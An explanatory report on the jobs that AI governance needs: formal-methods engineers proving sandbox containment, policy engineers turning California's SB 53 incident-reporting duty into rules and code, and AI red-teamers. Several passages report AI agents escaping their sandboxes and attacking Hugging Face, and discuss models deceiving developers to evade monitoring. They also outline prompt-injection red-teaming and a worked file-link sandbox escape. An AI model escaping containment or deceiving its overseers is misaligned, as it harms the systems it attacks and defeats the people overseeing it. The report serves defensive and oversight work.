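# Funding and staffing AI governance: formal-methods engineers, policy engineers and AI red-teamers

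## What is AI governance infrastructure, and who works on it?

AI governance infrastructure is the set of institutions, tests, software and procedures that people use to write, check and enforce rules for artificial intelligence. For example, if a law requires companies to report serious incidents, the infrastructure includes the office that receives the reports, the software that detects incidents, the procedure for deciding which ones are serious, and the staff who run all of this.

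"AI governance infrastructure" overlaps with several related terms. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* uses "AI governance" for the norms, institutions and processes through which societies shape the technology, and "AI safety" for efforts to keep systems reliable and prevent harm. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most governance work goes into the substance of rules and too little into how to produce and implement them. One of her proposals is a national registry where developers of the most capable models would disclose the scale of their training runs and the tests they have done. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers the engineering side, meaning analysis and tools that help policymakers see where to intervene, judge which options would work and enforce what they choose.

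Few countries have built such infrastructure from scratch. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 144 bodies with some part in governing AI, including nine dedicated AI regulators. Four in five of the institutions doing the work are older than their AI mandate. The study found only six binding legal provisions on testing, two of which set up an evaluation body without requiring any evaluations. It concludes that legal force is scarcer than institutional capacity. The Atlantic Council's essay *Want AI you can trust?* (July 2026) instead identifies the gap as a lack of mechanisms for existing bodies to share methods and incident reports. If either is right, hiring more engineers would solve only part of the problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also takes a broad view of what a government needs, looking for a permanent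 body, an earmarked budget, staff training and published inspection reports.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can write and run code, and wants to sell it in the European Union. If the model is among the most capable, the company is a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at no more than a year behind the state of the art.

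A policy engineer turns laws, standards or company rules into technical requirements, tests and enforcement software. This work can start before a model has finished training, by identifying the duties that will apply to it. For example, the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. Someone has to decide which events qualify, which logs would reveal them, who gets the alert and how quickly a report must go out.

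The legal text does not always settle these points. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, examined the reporting duty after several incidents in 2026. According to its analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving the software package repository RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Software cannot remove that uncertainty, so the policy engineer has to choose an interpretation, preferably with a lawyer, and build the check around it.

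Before release, the company will also want to test the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest of its network. A formal-methods engineer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what such a system must do, and then proves that the system meets it. For the sandbox, the specification might be that no program started inside can open a connection to an address that isn't on an approved list. Engineers often write the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a program that checks each step. Unlike an ordinary test, which tries only some programs, the proof covers every program started inside the sandbox. But the proof holds only if the real hardware and settings match its assumptions, and any escape route the specification omits stays open.

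The proof covers the sandbox rather than the model, because people cannot yet interpret the model's hundreds of billions of steps, which a learning algorithm produced. Hadfield contrasts the model with an aircraft's autopilot. Human programmers wrote the autopilot's rules, so engineers can trace a failure to the code.

People therefore learn about the model's behaviour largely by experimenting with it. An AI red-teamer searches a system for harmful or insecure behaviour so that the developer can fix it or report it. A red-teamer might coax the model into helping with a cyberattack, or hide instructions in a web page that it will process. The work overlaps with evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, but a red-teamer has more freedom to follow a lead. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems,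 which the developers addressed before release. A search that finds no problems is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

An auditor examines the evidence that all this work produces. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power went into training), from evaluation, which they apply to the organisation as well as the model. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, combines the two. The auditor comes from outside the company and sees non-public material such as governance records and details of the training process. The auditor, more likely a team than one person, has to understand a compliance check, a proof and a red-team report well enough to notice what each leaves out. The job continues after release because developers keep changing their systems, and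 an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Titles and employers

Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. “Policy engineer” covers at least two different jobs. In one, a programmer writes policy-as-code, which means rules in a machine-readable form that software can test and enforce. As IBM describes it, an engineer adds a policy file to the application's code, a colleague reviews it, automatic tests run, and a program called a policy engine then returns an “allow or deny” decision for every service it checks. Salesforce asks for hands-on experience with policy-as-code in an advertisement for a security engineer. Ritu Sinha, who heads data mesh engineering at the bank UBS, describes the use of one policy engine, Open Policy Agent, to enforce rules on data in real time.

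The other job, *AI Governance Policy Engineer* at the American motoring association AAA, is closer to compliance. The first line of the description shortens the title to "AI Governance Engineer". The person hired will turn regulation into controls and procedures, keep an inventory of AI models and prepare review board meetings. AAA wants a degree in computer science or a related field but lists no programming among the duties.

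People do much the same work under other job titles. OpenAI expects a cyber policy manager to translate threats into product requirements and enforcement standards. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* builds systems that detect unwanted model behaviour. On the job board AI Safety Careers, the security company Irregular seeks a “Technical Policy Researcher”, and the independent evaluator Transluce seeks an “AI Behaviour Engineer” whose tests should serve policy and oversight. Counting vacancies by title will therefore miss many of these jobs and include some that have little in common.

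The employers fall into five groups. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 LawAI study of how the US government could bring in experts during an AI emergency, found that most of the relevant expertise is outside government. This finding is based on interviews with practitioners, not a headcount. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while LawAI describes the federal teams, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as typically small and overextended. The third group is independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The fourth is universities and their institutes, such as Mila in Montreal, which has advertised for a developer to build a platform that tests the security of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The fifth is ordinary firms that deploy AI, such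 as AAA and UBS, whose staff govern the use of models usually trained by other companies.

### Where the three roles fit in a wider typology

The same study sorts “AI security talent” into eight categories so that federal agencies can take stock of the skills they have. The right-hand column below is an inference from the competences LawAI lists under each category, because LawAI did not design the categories around the three roles.

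| LawAI's category | Examples of the work | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Interpreting models; control and containment; safe training methods | Formal-methods engineer, for containment |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Capability tests; automated attack tools; tracing the causes of harmful outputs | Red-teamer |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Detecting collusion between agents; secure communication protocols | Red-teamer; formal-methods engineer, for protocols |
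| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Live monitoring; rollback; safe shutdown | Policy engineer, where a monitor enforces a rule |
| Adversarial defence | Removing backdoors and poisoned data; protecting model weights | None directly |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Resisting jailbreaks; monitoring abuse; securing interfaces | Red-teamer and policy engineer |
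| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing the origin of datasets; detecting contamination | None directly |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking controls against standards; writing safety cases | Policy engineer |

Red-teamers have their own category. Policy engineers fit best in the last row, which includes checking a model's security controls against the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. No category clearly covers formal-methods engineers, but an appendix to the study has a ninth heading, security engineering, where many of them would fit. It covers secure software development and access control. The appendix also mentions “formal safety-case authorship”, but a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe and need not contain a machine-checked proof.

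The list may leave out formal methods because LawAI was asking whom a government would need within days or weeks of a crisis, and software proofs are mostly work for calmer times. LawAI likewise considers red-teaming valuable mainly before a crisis. The typology is therefore useful for identifying skills but a weak guide to how many people routine governance needs.

### What counts as a shortage

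Employers and researchers often describe such people as scarce. Economists speak of a labour shortage when employers cannot fill posts at the pay they offer. If employers want 100 formal-methods engineers at $180,000 a year and 70 qualified people will work for that salary, the shortage is 30 posts. At $250,000, some employers would drop out and some engineers would move from other industries, so the gap might close. The shortage persists where pay cannot rise, as in parts of the US government, where LawAI points to salary ceilings. It also persists where newcomers need years of training before they can take the jobs. A post can also stay empty because the employer hires slowly or has advertised for the wrong skills, and more candidates would not fix that problem.

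Society could need more red-teamers even if every advertised post were full, because nobody had funded the extra posts. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) names a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills as one of the bottlenecks in AI reliability and security, and recommends targeted talent programmes. But that remark about skills comes in the introduction, as part of the case for doing the survey. The 53 respondents rated research areas for importance and tractability, and such ratings cannot show that posts are going unfilled. US hiring rules use "shortage" in another sense. The federal personnel office may let agencies skip some ordinary hiring steps where it finds a critical need or a "severe shortage of candidates".

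How a field responds to a shortage depends on its talent pipeline, the steps by which it attracts, selects, trains, employs and retains people. A fellowship, a funded and usually mentored placement of limited length, typically covers selection and training and is meant to lead to a job. Any step can limit how many workers the field gains. For example, a course that trains fifty red-teamers adds few workers if employers have money for only ten. If a developer raises its pay and hires away an evaluator's staff, the evaluator now has the vacancies and the field has gained nobody. A training programme also adds few workers if its graduates would have found similar work without it. Its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what they would otherwise have done, is then small no matter how many of them get jobs.

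### From the first institutes to the incidents of 2026

Governments began to need these skills much more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the US institute is called CAISI. The EU made a late revision to its draft AI Act to cover generative models. A US executive order placed some requirements on developers, but a later administration rescinded it.

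American states moved in the other direction. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. The total overstates demand for specialists because it includes bills on deepfakes and biased decision-making systems as well as rogue AI. For example, a prosecutor can enforce a ban on certain deepfakes without anyone red-teaming a frontier model.

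The incidents of 2026 were more directly relevant to the three roles. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 24 August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, which itself tests other organisations' models, had also disclosed serious failures to contain agents. LawAI and the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center, a Washington research centre, held an event on such failures that day. The audit laws of the same year also added to demand, because outside bodies that examine a developer's evidence need staff who can understand it.

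## What does a formal-methods engineer do?

*Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (Miyazono, 2025) divides a formal-methods engineer's job into the specification and the proof. In practice, the engineer also does a good deal of modelling before the proof and repair after it. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants a guarantee that no program inside a sandbox can write to a file outside it.

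### Stating the property

In logic, the guarantee might look like this:

For every program p and every file f: □ (inside(p) ∧ writes(p, f) → inside(f))

The box means "at every step", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". So at every step, if p is inside the sandbox and writes to f, then f is inside too. The formula has to hold in every possible run, including runs in which a program is trying to escape. The word "can" in the English version also refers to every possible run.

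To write the formula, the engineer has to settle points that the English leaves open. For example, a file can have two names, one in a sandbox folder and one elsewhere. The engineer could count a file as inside only if it is stored on disk space reserved for the sandbox. The formula also covers only writes by programs inside the sandbox. If one of them uses a printing service outside to save a file, the service does the writing and the formula still holds. The engineer needs to ask the developer whether that would count as an escape.

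### Modelling the sandbox and finding a flaw

The engineer next builds a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. For the sandbox, the model must include the programs, the files, the names that lead to each file, and the handles that programs hold. A handle is the reference an operating system gives a program when it opens a file. The model must also include every operation that changes any of these, such as opening a file, creating a link or passing a handle to another program. It can leave out the files' contents, because they don't affect where a program writes.

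Operating-system developers and proof specialists tend to want different models. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a compromise used in building the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and ran ordinary programs on it in a simulator. An automatic translator then converted the prototype into definitions for the proof assistant Isabelle, so the design team did not have to learn Isabelle first.

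Now suppose that the sandbox has a guard, a program that looks up the file name in each write request and approves the request if the name leads to a file inside. The engineer gives this design to a model checker, which explores every state that the model can reach. It would return a counterexample such as this one:

1. Program A, inside the sandbox, asks to write to "/box/notes", an ordinary file that is also inside.
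2. The guard looks up the name, finds a file inside and approves the request.
3. Program B, also inside, replaces "/box/notes" with a link to a file of passwords outside.
4. The operating system looks up the name again, follows the link and writes to the password file.

Testers could run the sandbox for months without seeing this, because program B has to act in the very short gap between the two look-ups. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) quotes engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, who found testing inadequate for subtle design errors because their code can reach an astronomical number of states. On a system as large as theirs, one-in-a-million events happen every second.

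The engineer can fix the design by having the operating system check and open the file in a single step that no other program can interrupt. Program A then gets a handle to that particular file, so changing which file the name refers to no longer affects which file Program A uses.

### Choosing a technique and completing the proof

Running the model checker again on the repaired design would take little effort, but it could still miss flaws. The number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of the system. Ten names that can each lead to any of ten files give ten billion arrangements, before counting programs or handles. Engineers therefore often check a small version of a system, with perhaps two programs and three files, and would miss a flaw that needs four programs to appear.

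With an automated solver, the engineer instead writes a formula meaning "the system follows its rules and a write still lands outside", and the solver looks for values that make it true. Any values it finds describe an attack. If it shows that none exist, it has proved that the attack is impossible in the cases the formula describes. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran old and new solvers on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best from 2011 took about 40. Heiser (2019), in *Verification and seL4*, notes that researchers have used solvers to prove simple systems fully correct without human help.

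Some tools prove less about a program but take less work to use. Facebook built one called Infer, which checks a programmer's changes in under ten minutes. It can rule out only a few kinds of error, such as resource leaks, and would be little use for the sandbox guarantee.

To cover any number of programs and files, the engineer will probably need an interactive proof, which a person works out in a proof assistant. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no operation can make false. For the sandbox, a good candidate is "every handle that an inside program holds leads to an inside file". If this is always true, and programs can write only through handles, the guarantee follows.

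The engineer then checks whether each operation keeps the invariant true. Opening a file does, because of the repair. Creating a link does too, since it produces no new handle. Passing a handle does not, because a program outside could pass a handle for an outside file to a program inside. The proof can't be completed until the engineer changes the design so that the operating system refuses such transfers. A similar problem arises when a new program inherits open handles from whatever launched it.

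The seL4 proof is mostly arguments like these. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, and about 80% of the properties in the proof concern keeping invariants true. One of the simpler invariants is that if a program has permission to reply to a thread (a running task), that thread must be waiting for a reply.

To extend a proof about a design to the code, the engineer must also prove refinement, meaning that the code never does anything the specification rules out. The seL4 team did this in two stages, first from an abstract specification to the translated prototype and then from the prototype to the final C program. Ordinary use of the kernel and early work on porting it to other processors had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the second stage of the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a lot of them could have crashed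 the kernel or opened a security hole.

The finished sandbox proof would still rest on several assumptions:

- The compiler, which turns the source code into machine instructions, does so correctly.
- The processor and disk behave as the model describes.
- The system starts up in the state that the proof takes as its starting point, with the right disk space reserved.
- The model includes every route to a file. A network card that can write directly to memory might provide another.

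Klein and colleagues made similar assumptions in 2009 about the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the hand-written machine code. They also conceded that a proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want. The team has since extended the proof to the compiled program and to more types of processor, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

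Assumptions do fail in practice. Fisher and colleagues describe a test in which John Regehr's research team found 325 bugs in C compilers. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, in a part that the proof did not cover and in the compiler's model of the hardware. In CompCert's verified middle section, the team found none of the errors that it had found in every other compiler. The seL4 project still tests its kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes to be correct.

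### What the seL4 proof cost

Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself.

Assuming 220 working days a year, 20 person-years is 4,400 days, or about half a day per line of C. Counting only the 11 person-years specific to seL4 gives just over a quarter of a day. Both figures are slightly too low, because Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines.

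Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to take 8 person-years, with 6 for proof and 2 for design and coding. They estimated that building a comparable kernel in the ordinary way, with no proof, would take 4. Their forecast for the second kernel may be optimistic, since they had developed the method themselves. They also compared their work with a high-level security certification, which would have given less assurance and, by an industry rule of thumb, cost $87 million for a program of this size.

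Other projects suggest that the work needed per line of code varies widely. Fisher and colleagues list RockSalt, a verified sandbox for web browsers, which took just under two person-years and has about 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof. That could be as much as four working days per line of code. CompCert took three person-years and has 42,000 lines of code and proof together. Fisher and colleagues think CompCert was easier because one can state briefly what a correct compiler does, and because its proof splits into more than ten separate parts.

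The engineer also has to update the proof whenever the code changes. In the seL4 project the cost depended less on the number of new lines than on how many invariants they affected:

| Change to seL4 | Design and coding | Extra proof work |
|---|---|---|
| A new command that combines existing ones | One day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5 to 2 years |
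| A new kind of single-use reply permission | Less than 5% of the code | About one year |

The times are for one person. The reply permission took a lot of work because it broke assumptions used in many other parts of the proof. A developer that updates its sandbox every week would have to keep the verified part small and stable, or employ people to repair the proof continually.

### The HACMS quadcopter

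The best-known test of this approach against human attackers is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a project that DARPA, the US military's research agency, completed in 2017. Fisher and colleagues, who were among its managers, report that at the start, a team of professional attackers had six weeks with a small quadcopter drone, its documents and its source code. The attackers were able to connect to the drone in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the drone themselves.

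The engineers then replaced the drone's processor and rewrote much of its software, mostly in a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the drone would discard any message without valid credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that arrived. The attackers spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in remotely.

The second phase was closer to the sandbox problem. The engineers used seL4 to divide one of the drone's computers into two sealed partitions, with the critical software in one and an ordinary Linux system running a camera application in the other. They gave the attackers full administrator control of the Linux side. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application but could not escape their partition or affect the drone's flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that DARPA later let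 anyone try to hack the drone at the DEF CON security conference, and nobody succeeded.

The tests of the flight software are good evidence that a small verified core can contain a compromised program, which is what an AI developer would want from a sandbox. An opinion piece in Defense One (2025) goes too far in concluding that the proofs made the software "unbreakable", because the tests excluded physical attacks and attacks on the hardware. The tests also do not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the engineers changed the hardware, the programming language and the design at the same time.

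### Uses in AI governance

Formal-methods engineers can apply their skills most directly to securing the computers that run AI models. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page, takes its topic from a study by the research institute RAND on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that could protect trained models from the most capable governments. Some connections would carry data in only one direction, and engineers would prove that the protocols linking different security zones are correct. RAND considers this feasible with existing technology but recommends it mainly for uses such as national security and emergency response, because the software would be fixed and outside connections limited. Fixed software would be a serious drawback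 for most AI companies, but it would also mean they didn't have to repair the proofs after each software change.

RAND is also paying for an attempt to verify software already in use. *High Voltage*, by the verification company Galois, describes its joint project with Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program that encrypts network connections. At the seL4 rate of half a day per line, this would take one person almost three years. The companies hope AI assistance will make it much faster. This is a hard test, since Fisher and colleagues found it easier to develop a program and its proof together and advise against trying to verify existing code.

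A second use is checking AI agents' actions against rules. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The sandbox rule becomes □(write → inside), where □ means "always". At each step of an agent's log, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, labels whether the agent wrote to a file and whether that file was inside the sandbox. A conventional program then uses these labels to update the formula, which becomes false the first time the agent breaks the rule.

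Runtime monitoring gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof about the sandbox, because it covers only the run the monitor sees. But it works on agents whose inner workings nobody can analyse. It can also handle rules about the order of events, such as "if a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid". No finite log can show a breach of that rule as written, because the payment might still arrive, so anyone who wants to enforce it has to add a deadline.

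Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on agents in three simulated settings: parcel delivery, a cooking game and science experiments. They compared it with asking an LLM to read the whole log and find the breaches. Even small models that only labelled events, while the program did the rest, matched or beat the largest models working alone. In a separate test, models had to judge whether one event followed another, and small models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart. The largest models handled that rule, but they too lost accuracy when the rules became more complex.

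These results should be read with caution because the researchers used their own program, with perfect labels, to decide the right answers. Any mismatch between a formula and its English version would therefore count against the LLM judges. Some of those judges have also since been replaced by stronger models. The researchers' mathematical guarantee that the monitor never reports a false breach also depends on perfect labels, but an LLM's labels may be wrong.

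Cloud providers use similar reasoning to check access policies, the rules that determine who can read or change stored data. Suppose a hospital's policy should keep outsiders away from patient records. An engineer can use a solver to check whether any outsider's request would get through, rather than testing a sample of requests. If one would, the solver returns it as a counterexample. sysdesign-wiki's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) summarises an interview in which Cook, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, describes ten years of proofs about the company's most important security components. These components include the program that interprets access policies, the cryptography, and the layer that separates customers' virtual machines. AWS now also offers automated-reasoning checks to filter false statements from AI outputs.

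### What nobody can yet prove about a large neural network

Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model will never help with a cyberattack, deceive its user or try to leave its sandbox. Part of the difficulty is specifying these properties: an engineer can define "inside the sandbox" in terms of disk space, but nobody has a comparable definition of "harmful advice" that covers every possible conversation. Even with a definition, the engineer would struggle to find invariants because, unlike the seL4 kernel, a model's parameters are not designed to make a proof manageable. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) notes that a model's weights and code give no external sign of whether it would follow a launch order it had been told to refuse.

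Researchers have proved narrower properties of much smaller networks. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned reference page from Delegation Risk Framework, gives examples of networks that classify small pictures of digits and everyday objects. The proofs show that limited changes to a picture's pixels will not change the network's answer. A guarantee about what a chatbot will say would have to cover far more.

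There may also be limits that better tools cannot remove. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, according to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. The proof does not show how to find the prompts that work, and Vassilev thinks developers can still make them hard to find. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues separately that if it were practical to prove that a drone could not crash or cause harm in the physical world, such proofs would be so valuable that several should already exist. The HACMS results are consistent with this, because the engineers proved how the drone's software would treat messages, not that the drone would stay in the air.

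Some researchers are more optimistic. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented methods for certifying properties such as whether a model writes secure code. According to the abstract, these methods can give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red-teaming. That could be very useful for evaluation, but a certificate for a defined range of prompts would not show how the model behaves outside that range.

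Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes a more modest aim, in which formal methods could "potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems whose behaviour is unpredictable.

### Skills and how long they take to learn

The table below lists six main skills, inferred from the seL4 and HACMS projects. Employers may want a different mix, and few people are likely to be equally strong in all six.

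| Skill | Use in the sandbox example | Use in seL4 or HACMS |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and specification | Deciding what "inside" means | Four person-months on seL4's abstract specification |
| Proof assistants | Showing that each operation keeps the invariant true | 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle |
| Model checkers and solvers | Finding the swapped file name | Checking that the drone's components work together as designed |
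| Functional programming | Writing a model that a proof assistant can use | The Haskell prototype |
| Systems programming | Knowing how links and handles behave | Writing a fast kernel in C |
| Security | Noticing the printing service that the formula misses | Deciding which attacks the drone had to withstand |

Fisher and colleagues say that interactive proof assistants require PhD-level expertise, and a doctorate typically takes three to six years. But they also note that universities had begun to teach proof assistants to undergraduates, and Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* finds that recent advances have reduced the specialised knowledge needed. AI systems that write proofs could reduce it further. Many programmers can benefit from formal methods without learning them. At Facebook, for example, programmers only had to fix the problems that Infer found.

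Experience with proofs in pure mathematics transfers only partly. Mathematicians and security engineers may use the same proof assistant, but a mathematician usually starts from a short statement whose meaning other mathematicians already accept. One example is the four colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Its machine-checked proof has about 60,000 lines, less than a third as many as the original proof of the seL4 microkernel, according to Trustworthy Systems. Nobody has a similarly short statement of what a correct microkernel does, and Fisher and colleagues invite readers to try writing one.

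Unlike a theorem, software also changes after the proof is finished, and attackers look for ways around the proof's assumptions. A mathematician who already uses Lean would have a head start on the proof, but would still have to learn how operating systems work and how people break into them.

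## What does a policy engineer do?

The title "policy engineer" covers two jobs. In the first, an engineer builds software that enforces rules, often by writing the rules as code ("policy-as-code"). In the second, someone with technical knowledge supplies the definitions, thresholds and tests that go into a law, a standard or a company's policy. Many people do some of each, because writing an automated check often reveals that the rule behind it is unclear.

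Of the vacancies described earlier, those at Salesforce and Anthropic are for the first job, and those at OpenAI and AAA are closer to the second. An applicant could have the computing degree that AAA wants but not the policy-as-code experience that Salesforce wants.

Governments also need people for the second job. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). By 1 January 2027, and every year afterward, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change this definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A computing threshold does well on the first two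 points because a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance, but less well on the third because outsiders rarely see training records.

### Turning a reporting duty into a rule

SB 53 also shows how the first job works. In the version that the governor signed in September 2025, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

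1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

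A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

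An engineer automating the duty first lists the facts needed to apply the rule. The sources and division of labour in this table are suggestions, since SB 53 leaves both to the developer.

| Input | Likely source | Who can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations in training | Training logs, including later fine-tuning | Software |
| Time of discovery | An alert or a staff report | Software, once a lawyer has chosen which event counts |
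| Death or bodily injury | Customers, police or hospitals | A person, who must also judge the cause |
| Loss of control | Logs of the model's actions | A person |
| Deception of the developer | The same logs | A person |
| Evaluation designed to elicit deception | A test plan filed beforehand | Software, if the plan names the behaviour |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The developer's risk assessment | A person |
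| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident team | A person |
| Report sent | A copy of the submission | Software |

Software can track deadlines and handle the paperwork, but people have to decide most of what makes an incident reportable. Deciding when the deadline starts also takes legal judgment, because SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company might discover an incident when its monitoring software raises an alert, when an engineer reads the alert, or when a reviewer concludes that the event qualifies. Suppose the alert arrives on Friday evening and an engineer reads it on Monday morning. If the alert counts as discovery, the 24-hour deadline has already passed, but if reading it does, the company still has 24 hours to report. Counting from the alert is safer, but the company would then need staff to review alerts all weekend.

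The engineer also has to work from the statute rather than a summary. A committee summary from the California State Assembly gives developers 15 days from the incident, but the statute counts the 15 days from discovery. If an incident happens on 1 March and the developer discovers it on 10 March, the deadline is 16 March according to the summary and 25 March under the statute.

The rule needs several exceptions. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that was already public in much the same form, or from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule can then meet its state duty by complying with that rule, so the software needs to record which set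 of requirements applies.

The report requires only brief evidence, namely the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The developer would be wise to keep the original alert as well, with the name of whoever made each judgement, in case the state later asks why it did or did not report.

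Finally, the engineer writes test cases, made-up incidents for which a lawyer has already agreed the right answer:

| Event | Correct result | Mistake the test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and a reviewer finds materially increased catastrophic risk | Report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | Counting from the incident |
| The model does the same in an evaluation designed to elicit it | No report | Leaving out the exception |
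| A model escapes control and injures someone, and others are in immediate danger | Tell an authority within 24 hours and report to Cal OES within 15 days | Assuming that the first message replaces the second |
| An intruder copies the weights, which costs the company money but injures nobody | No report | Using the wrong definition |
| A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million has a reportable incident | Report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | Confusing the duty with the penalty |
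| A reviewer has not decided whether an event qualifies | Remind the reviewer | Treating "undecided" as "no" |

The stolen weights case is easy to get wrong because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The whistleblower definition includes thefts that cause only property damage, but the reporting definition does not. The smaller developer's case is also easy to get wrong, because every frontier developer has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Requiring two reports for the escaped model is a cautious interpretation of the law, and a lawyer might find a narrower one.

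The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. Assuming it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, only the clause on deception could make it reportable. A reviewer would have to decide whether OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI when they escaped their sandbox, and whether the test they were taking was designed to elicit deception. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks this was a mistake.

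OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. To automate this monitoring, an engineer would need new inputs, such as who owns the computer the model is contacting. Software could often look that up, but someone would still have to decide whether "could" includes a failed attempt.

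### How a policy engine evaluates the rule

Once people have supplied their judgements, a policy engine can apply the rest of the rule. One such engine is Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose rules are in a language called Rego. A simplified rule for the 15-day deadline might look like this:

```
default overdue := false

overdue if {
    input.frontier_model
    input.critical_incident
    not input.state_report_sent
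    input.days_since_discovery > 15
}
```

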